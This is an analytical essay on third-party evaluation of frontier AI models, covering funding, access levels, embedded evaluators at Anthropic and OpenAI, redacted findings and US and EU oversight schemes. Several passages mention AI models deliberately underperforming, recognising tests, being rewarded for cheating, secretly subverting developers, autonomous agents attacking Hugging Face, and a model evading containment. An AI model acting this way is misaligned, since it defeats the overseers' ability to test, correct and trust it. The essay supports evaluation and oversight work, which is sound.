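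Governments can fund evaluators without having a commercial stake in the results, and they can require developers to cooperate. METR already earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. But a publicly funded evaluator can have reason to fear ministers instead of the developer. A government that wants its national companies to win may not welcome a finding that slows them down, and a new administration can cut the budget.

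A compulsory levy is the best way to fund evaluations that decide whether a dangerous model may be used. A body that neither the developers nor the evaluators control should assign the evaluators. Fees are acceptable when the stakes are lower, such as when a company wants a second opinion before it buys a chatbot, because the buyer can pay the evaluator. Philanthropy should continue to fund critics of the official system, who will need money that the system cannot withdraw. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed arrangement could do more to protect AI companies than people. A single public funder with no outside critics would carry that risk too.

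## What evaluators may see and what they may publish

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest and full access to a developer's records can still leave the public with little evidence that readers can check for themselves. In the invented evaluation described earlier, a developer reports a score of 70.6% for a model that passed 60 of 100 tasks. Suppose the developer opens its records to an outside team, which finds four worse runs that the developer never mentioned. If the developer can remove those runs from the team's report, readers learn that the team considers the score misleading, but they don't learn why and can't check whether the team is right.

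This became a practical problem in September 2026, when several leading developers called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published that month, is about how to make those evaluators' results useful.

### Levels of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not explain what that means in practice. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to define it. They separate how far evaluators can get into a model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They then combine these into three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

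| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "black-box" | Queries before release, including to versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning | Broad topics in the training data; the developer's statements about its own test results; details of safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| 2, "grey-box" | Further training on the evaluator's own examples; the probability of each token | Detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods; the settings used in service | At least 20 working days |
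| 3, "white-box" | The model's internal calculations; full access to its safety filters | A breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

Queries alone can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times still has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing it. At level 2, the evaluator can read the model's token probabilities. If the answer consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the model will produce it with a probability of 0.001 (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05). An evaluator who knows which wording to look for can find this out with a single request.

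Further training can also help show whether a model that will not explain how to make a toxin lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse. If it explains after a little extra training on examples that do not contain the answer, it already had the knowledge. At level 3, evaluators can also look for internal signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. Outside researchers have used such methods on models that anyone can download, but as of January 2026 none had tried them on a leading company's closed model.

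Deeper access is of little use if evaluators don't have time to use it. Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, far less than the 20 working days considered appropriate for most evaluations under the European code. Charnock and colleagues regard level 1 access as the minimum under the code and think developers can already provide level 2. They worked from public information, so some developers may privately give more access than they knew about.

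Their access levels are meant for tests of dangerous abilities and do not cover conversations with staff. An evaluator with level 3 access could examine every calculation inside a model without learning that its engineers had ignored a warning.

### Risks before release

Testing only the finished model can also miss risks that arise while a company is training it or using it internally. Apollo Research, which specialises in whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, will look for such risks at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

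1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did attempt it, its reasoning would be detectable.

An outsider with only a finished model could test the second claim and part of the fourth. Testing the others requires the company's records. A model might pass every final test because it has learned to recognise tests, while its training records might show that it was rewarded for cheating. Harm can also occur before release. Most of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, so a test of OpenAI's finished products would not have covered them.

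OpenAI will give Apollo selected unreleased models, copies saved at different points in training, relevant training data, and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged. Apollo's six-person team can also question researchers. A model can change so much before release that findings from early testing no longer apply to it, so early testing can supplement a test of the final version but cannot replace it.

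### The security case for limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict some kinds of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describes the risks. Someone who steals a model's weights can run an exact copy, and someone who learns how the developer trained it may be able to build a similar one. An intruder who can alter the weights could remove the model's safeguards or plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user.

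The paper rates each type of access against each type of risk. The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous overall, and sending queries and reading test results are among the least dangerous. But every type carries some risk. A competitor can train an imitation on a model's answers, and an evaluator's password can leak or keep working after the project ends.

There is little evidence that evaluators have caused such harm. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their ratings are only indicative. Most of their examples come from outside evaluation, such as the case of a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets. In the closest case, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network. Google, which has an interest in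 how much access evaluators receive, supported the project behind the paper, though the paper does not necessarily represent Google's views.

The paper recommends controlling access rather than refusing it altogether. Developers can keep the weights in sealed hardware, prevent evaluators from exporting files, log every session, and issue accounts that expire. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that evaluators could study a model's internal calculations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The two papers use the same three labels for levels of access, but Hurel and colleagues include the weights in their top level. A contract that promises "white-box access" should therefore list what the evaluator will get.

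These controls limit what material an evaluator can take away. A useful report rarely needs to contain a model's weights, so the controls do not determine what the evaluator may publish. A developer that wants to remove a finding from a report needs a separate justification.

### Terms for working inside a developer

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator that works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. The AI Evaluator Forum set out five conditions for such work in its open letter of 18 September 2026:

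1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control.
2. Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits.
5. Evaluators have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees.

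More than 100 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and other evaluators that would gain from these conditions, though everyone signed in a personal capacity.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. 春夏冬 (2026) writes in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that their access is almost the same as that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto publication, but EconoTimes reports that it can require the six to redact certain sensitive findings.

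OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares the two companies' terms with the Forum's letter.

| | The Forum's letter | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for customers' data | Almost the same as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the evaluation |
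| Scope | Models, serious incidents, training, deployment, oversight and safeguards | Assessments of risk, including reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports | Agreed topics, initially alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
| Payment | No payment that depends on the findings | METR accepts none, but uses free tokens | METR accepts none; Apollo's general policy is to charge market rates |
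| Redaction | Only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | Anthropic can remove certain sensitive information | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but under Apollo's terms not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's terms on access come closer to the letter. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's terms fall short of the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil a separate pledge, which companies made under the White House Accord, to work with independent evaluators, and Mowshowitz accepts that they may. He also welcomes the choice of partners, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do this.

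The agreements differ considerably. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. It could make OpenAI's models safer, but it does less to hold the company accountable, because the work is mainly for OpenAI itself.

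An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule prevents a careless remark from becoming a published finding, and OpenAI can later be held to a formal statement. But the rule also gives OpenAI control over testimony that no document supports, which may be the only evidence that staff ignored a warning.

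OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. The Forum's letter accepts redaction only through a process with a time limit, which would prevent a company from delaying a report indefinitely. Neither protection helps an evaluator whose project ends. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and OpenAI can decline to invite it back. The secure funding that the letter calls for would not restore an evaluator's access.

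### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed example so far of deep access combined with heavy redaction. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could leave outsiders less time to notice a problem.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of work for one person. The staff held about fifteen interviews and used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data.

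*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of its access as "unprecedented". The access covered measurements from several stages of training, the computing power that Anthropic devoted to each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. By Charnock and colleagues' definition, it had no access to those models, yet it saw more of the company than most evaluators with level 1 access would.

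The team's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Most members, but not all, agreed with the central estimate.

The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. On this measure, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to analyse them. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

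The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. This may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The benchmark data therefore support some acceleration but do not establish a doubling on their own.

METR also tried to identify the cause. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training and guessed, with much less certainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these polls little weight. Someone who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for the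 training run, and many quick experiments produce nothing useful.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot follow the rest of the argument. Mowshowitz reports that the redacted material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether the acceleration will continue. METR could disclose Anthropic's redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

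The table lets readers see that material was redacted. In the invented evaluation, a buyer would learn from it that the report left out four runs the evaluators considered important. The buyer still could not judge whether another expert would interpret those runs the same way. In the Anthropic case, experts might well disagree, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain how to combine it.

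METR had published with far fewer restrictions earlier in the year. It said in its Frontier Risk Report that no redacted information was important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The difference in subject matter probably explains much of this, since competitors would gain more from a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research than from an account of its AI agents operating without authorisation.

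Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, according to Brinsa. The second reason is also a safety argument if rapid progress is dangerous, but it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell which reason decided a particular redaction.

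The timing makes the redactions harder to judge. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Potential investors as well as rival laboratories would therefore read the assessment. There is no evidence that the share sale influenced the redactions, but it gave Anthropic another reason to care about what was published. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and said that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

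### Public and private wording

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's public position was that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

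The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

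The public wording was not false, and METR's later estimates are compatible with it. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. The comparison is rough because METR measured progress against an earlier period, while Anthropic measured research speed against a hypothetical company without AI. The problem was that the public version left out Anthropic's private view that the factor might already be above two. Without that, a reader would have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that the company was comfortably below two.

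The difference affects how readers judge the company's safety decisions. METR reviewed the same report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying, as Mowshowitz quotes her, that Anthropic appeared to have passed the point that its own policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

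Readers learned of METR's doubts on 5 November, almost four months after the date the review considered. An evaluator who sees the private version early can warn a company's management in time, but the public can react only once the report appears.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk claims

METR had already reviewed other risk claims by Anthropic and criticised several of them. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The company's report relied partly on a survey of how staff used AI, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and framing, and because people find it difficult to answer such questions accurately.

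The August report also covered misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

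That reasoning supports a "low" rating only while the models remain limited. Each improvement weakens the argument, and METR's November estimate suggests that the improvements are coming faster. If the risk were low because of good safeguards, it might stay low when a more capable model arrives.

The October review also shows that leaving evidence out of a public report can mislead readers. Examples that Anthropic withheld led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An evaluator with access to such evidence can correct readers' impression by saying whether it supports a more or less favourable view, even if the evaluator cannot reveal the details.

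METR acknowledges the limits of its reviews. It was not confident that its methods in the misalignment review would have detected a higher risk. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, METR says it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold non-public evidence, such as internal test results. A company that announces that "METR agreed with us" would be leaving out these limits. METR's agreement is the opinion of a well-informed outsider, which is stronger evidence than the company's word but does not guarantee safety.

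### Publishing evidence or judgement

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity in September, Cotra (2026) had argued against relying on such opinions. She argues that outside evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. In her view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. Without the agreed rules that financial auditors use to check a company's books, AI evaluators must rely on difficult scientific judgements to reach a verdict.

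She gives three reasons for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which social and legal barriers make it hard for competitors to share privately in detail. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from rapid progress than its employees do, could help write safety standards. And readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but would not have to accept the evaluators' interpretation of the evidence.

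Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. She offers METR's report on the Hugging Face attack as an example of how open an evaluator can still be. The report explained its methods but omitted the prompts and code, and she believes a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after her essay, did not meet this standard.

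Anthropic takes a different approach, giving evaluators deep access and having them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public, so that outsiders can understand its systems as well as it does. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but says that some safety information would help malicious actors and that other information, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Relying on evaluators in this way is sensible for instructions that would help someone build a weapon, but less convincing for evidence about the speed of research, because the public needs that evidence to weigh the risk and the company decides how much to release.

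Redaction also makes an evaluator's own ties matter more, including the social connections to AI companies for which SE Gyges criticised METR. Readers can check whether those connections have softened a conclusion when METR publishes its evidence, but not when Anthropic removes it. By criticising Anthropic's reports in May and October, METR showed that it is willing to publish unwelcome findings. This counts against the suspicion that it is merely a friendly reviewer, but it does not establish that METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly.

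A second evaluator could check that reading by examining the same redacted material, reaching its own conclusion, and publishing any disagreement with the first, while the material itself stayed private. The Forum's second condition is a step toward this arrangement, as is STREAM's exception for dangerous details that an independent body has seen. A second evaluation would cost more and expose the secrets to more people, but it would be especially valuable for an assessment like METR's, on which the evaluator's own team did not entirely agree.

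Redactions could also expire, because details of a training method that might help a competitor today might be common knowledge in a year. A developer could agree to a release date for each redaction and justify any extension to an outside party. It could also publish less precise figures, such as whether a bottleneck was getting better or worse, without revealing how it was addressing it.

Access helps only if evaluators have the skill to use it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests are particularly useful because a second team can run them without relying on the first team's judgement.

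All of these arrangements still need the developer's consent. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

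## Who governs evaluators and what their findings can trigger

A subpoena could get Congress one report from one company, but it would not settle who is fit to evaluate an AI model or what a developer must do once an evaluator reports a problem. A good answer to one of these questions achieves little without an answer to the other. In Gujarat, the regulator could close a plant that polluted too much, but the auditors it relied on were misreporting. METR can find serious problems inside an AI company, but the company may carry on as before.

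### Deciding who is fit to evaluate

The simplest arrangement is a voluntary standard such as AEF-1. An evaluator declares that it meets the standard, a developer chooses the evaluator, and nobody else checks the declaration unless a critic chooses to. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the association of leading developers, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide whether to have its own work assessed.

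An accreditation body inspects evaluators and certifies those it finds competent. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, says he would set up accreditation first because clients cannot tell which firms can do the work. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, argues that an audit paid for by the client will always look biased unless accreditors oversee the auditors. Both men's firms could gain business from accreditation, but clients do need to know which auditors are competent. A developer could still pick the most lenient accredited firm, and Gujarat's auditors were also formally qualified.

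As introduced in 2025 with Fathom's backing, California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private verifiers to certify AI models. Designations would last three years, and the attorney general could renew or revoke them. A developer with a certificate would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Supporters expected verifiers to update their rules faster than a legislature could. But developers could look for the most lenient verifier, and the legal protection would give them more reason to do so.

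A government can also employ evaluators itself. It can then compel access and does not have to worry about losing a client, though ministers may have their own reasons to prefer a mild report.

| | Who appoints the evaluator | Who checks it | Who can remove it | Who can sue it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | The developer | Readers and critics | The developer, by not hiring it again | Mainly its client, for breach of contract |
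| Accreditation | The developer, from an accredited list | The accreditor | The accreditor can withdraw its approval | Mainly its client |
| State-licensed verifier (SB 813) | The state licenses it and the developer chooses it | The attorney general | The attorney general can revoke the licence | Its client, and possibly injured people under ordinary negligence law |
| Government evaluator | A minister or agency | Courts, legislators and state auditors | The government | Developers can challenge binding decisions, but broad immunity blocks most claims for damages |

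In all three private arrangements, the developer chooses who does the job. A licensing authority could assign verifiers instead, as the researchers did in Gujarat, but it would then need someone to monitor the verifiers as a group. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, provided for such monitoring. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill directed the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether AI auditors remained independent of the industry.

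### How much assurance an audit gives

A licence shows that an evaluator is competent, but a competent evaluator with a week and a chat window can't vouch for much. A 2026 paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, the nonprofit that Miles Brundage heads, deals with this by grading the audit instead of the auditor. It proposes four assurance levels:

1. A time-limited audit of particular AI systems. Auditors see some private information but take much of the company's account on trust. The best outside testing today is roughly at this level.
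2. A broader audit with deeper access, which also covers how the company makes safety decisions and uses models internally. Auditors check more of what they are told against records.
3. An audit with enough access to rule out most of the ways in which a company could mislead the auditors.
4. Continuous verification that would work even against a company determined to deceive. Rival governments could use it to enforce a treaty.

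The paper treats the first two levels as feasible now. It recommends that every leading developer reach level 1 and that the most advanced move to level 2 soon. The higher levels depend on methods that are not yet practical. Sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs that need less computation would help with some of these levels.

Lawmakers can require an audit level without naming a test that may soon be out of date. The levels also stop a company from advertising a week of testing as if it were an inspection of its records. However, a level describes the strength of the evidence, not the verdict. A level 2 audit may find that a company is dangerous, so "audited to level 2" on a product page would tell a buyer very little without the findings.

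### The European rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the most developed duty to use outside evaluators. The duty applies to developers that have signed the code and whose models pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example through help with chemical weapons or a loss of human control. These developers must have independent outsiders evaluate the model in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate security, and must agree to protect confidential information.

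A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process with acceptable results. It can also go ahead without an outside evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed to appoint one. In that case, it must treat the lack of outside evidence as an added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

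Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, because not every small update needs a fresh audit and a shortage of evaluators shouldn't block every release. But the developer makes the safety comparison itself, and it may get no suitable applicants if it offers evaluators poor access and little time. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, would have to check the terms of the call for evaluators as well as the number of replies.

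The code also requires developers to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access for research after release, and not to take legal action against those who follow agreed rules. This matters because developers choose the topic of an evaluation they commission but not the topic of this research.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate models itself when a developer's documents are not enough to show compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access through the developer's service or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts who are independent of AI providers. The Act leaves the detailed procedure, including how those experts are selected, to separate implementing rules.

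The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation. These powers make developers accountable in Bovens's full sense.

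California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is weaker on this point. It requires large developers to publish their approach to outside assessment but does not require them to undergo any. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the way California implements the law to influence AI governance well beyond the state.

### What companies did with outside findings

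Regulators have backed few evaluations so far, so developers could decide how to respond. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looks for public evidence of their responses. The researchers collected 449 reports on leading models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and then sorted the findings in stages.

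| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings in the reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks | 211 |
| Adverse results that also met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
| Significant risks with a specific, proportionate public response from the company | 25 |

The researchers counted a company as responding only if it announced a specific measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access limit, and said that the finding had prompted it. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 significant risks (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse results in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

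Developers may have privately addressed some of the risks in the 86%. A company may fix a weakness quietly because announcing the repair would draw attention to it or help someone sue. If developers had silently fixed half of those 154 risks, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57%, and the study would still have found public responses to only 14%. The figures also depend on the researchers' judgement of what counts as proportionate. Some findings were only a few months old when the study appeared in November, and several may describe the same weakness in different words.

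So the study is weak evidence about how safe the models became, but much better evidence about accountability. Neither an evaluator who reported one of those 154 risks nor a customer can point to a public record that the company fixed it. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

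Under American transport law, an investigator can be owed a response without having the power to punish. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot order changes. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. An AI developer could have the same duty to answer each finding, and the evaluator would later check whether any promised fix worked. Sensitive details could go to a regulator instead of the public.

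### What a finding would trigger in the United States

If an outside evaluator found in early 2027 that a company's new model could get around the controls meant to contain it, the consequences would depend on which American scheme applied. Most of these schemes are still proposals.

The voluntary White House Accord is already in effect. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, and a committee of its own board to consider the auditor's reports. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'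 safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it.

On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that they will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

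Under these deadlines, an auditor hired in December may have to start work a month before the company has written the standards it sets for itself. In the example, the auditor's finding would go to the company's directors. They are a real forum because they can dismiss the chief executive, but they answer to shareholders, and the Accord doesn't oblige them to share the finding with anyone else. A company that publicly promised an audit and never arranged one might still face a claim of deceiving the public, similar to part of California's case against OpenAI. The Accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time".

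The US testing framework has almost the opposite weakness. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary system that gives the government access to leading models before release, and officials and the companies agreed on the details in early August. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration declined to publish the final framework, and recalls that in June the government had used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access. That gives companies good reason to treat the "voluntary" tests as compulsory. So the government can act on an alarming result, but outsiders don't know which result would lead it to act or how a developer could appeal.

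*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories objected to the secrecy. The organisation Protect Democracy sued for the documents and received 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that these pages disclosed very little. The reasons for hiding test questions do not apply to the rules on who must take part, who decides and how to appeal. A small company needs to know these rules before it spends money on a model it may not be able to release.

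Three proposals in Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the proposals on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Scheme | Who tests | What the alarming finding could trigger | Status in December 2026 |
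|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires | A report to a committee of the company's board | Voluntary and in effect |
| US testing framework | The government | Unpublished, but the government has used export controls against released models | Voluntary and in effect |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | A government order blocking the model, without binding federal safety standards to judge it by | Revised bill |
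| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refusal of the approval that a model needs before release | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | A block on release for failing government standards or posing an unacceptable danger | Discussion draft |

FRONTIER, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, has changed considerably since July. The earlier version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum post on that version, describes a licensing system for outside verifiers, emergency powers covering models in internal use, and a ban on new state laws about AI audits. The revised bill drops the restriction on stronger state laws and has lost its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who is still in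 talks with Trahan.

The bills place the burden of proof on different parties. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the developer would need approval, so the example model would stay off the market while the dispute continued. Under FRONTIER, the government would have to decide to intervene, and without binding standards, its lawyers would have to argue from the facts of each case that the model was dangerous.

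The SAFE AI Act would go furthest of the three proposals. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced its outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three. Government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would have covered the internal model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

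Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment. If it became law in March 2027, the embedded evaluators would probably not start until September 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. None of the three bills is likely to pass soon in its current form. If they have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

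### Immature methods and a small field

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, warns that the evaluation methods and certified assessors such a system needs do not yet exist. Khan's main concern is that the law could come to depend on evaluations before they are ready. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Brown told Fathom that the field is "still the Wild West", with no agreed standard for how much testing is enough.

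Experience with benchmarks supports the worry that laws could lock in flawed tests. If a 2025 law had required developers to report scores on SWE-bench Verified, it would have locked in a test that OpenAI abandoned in February 2026. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition.

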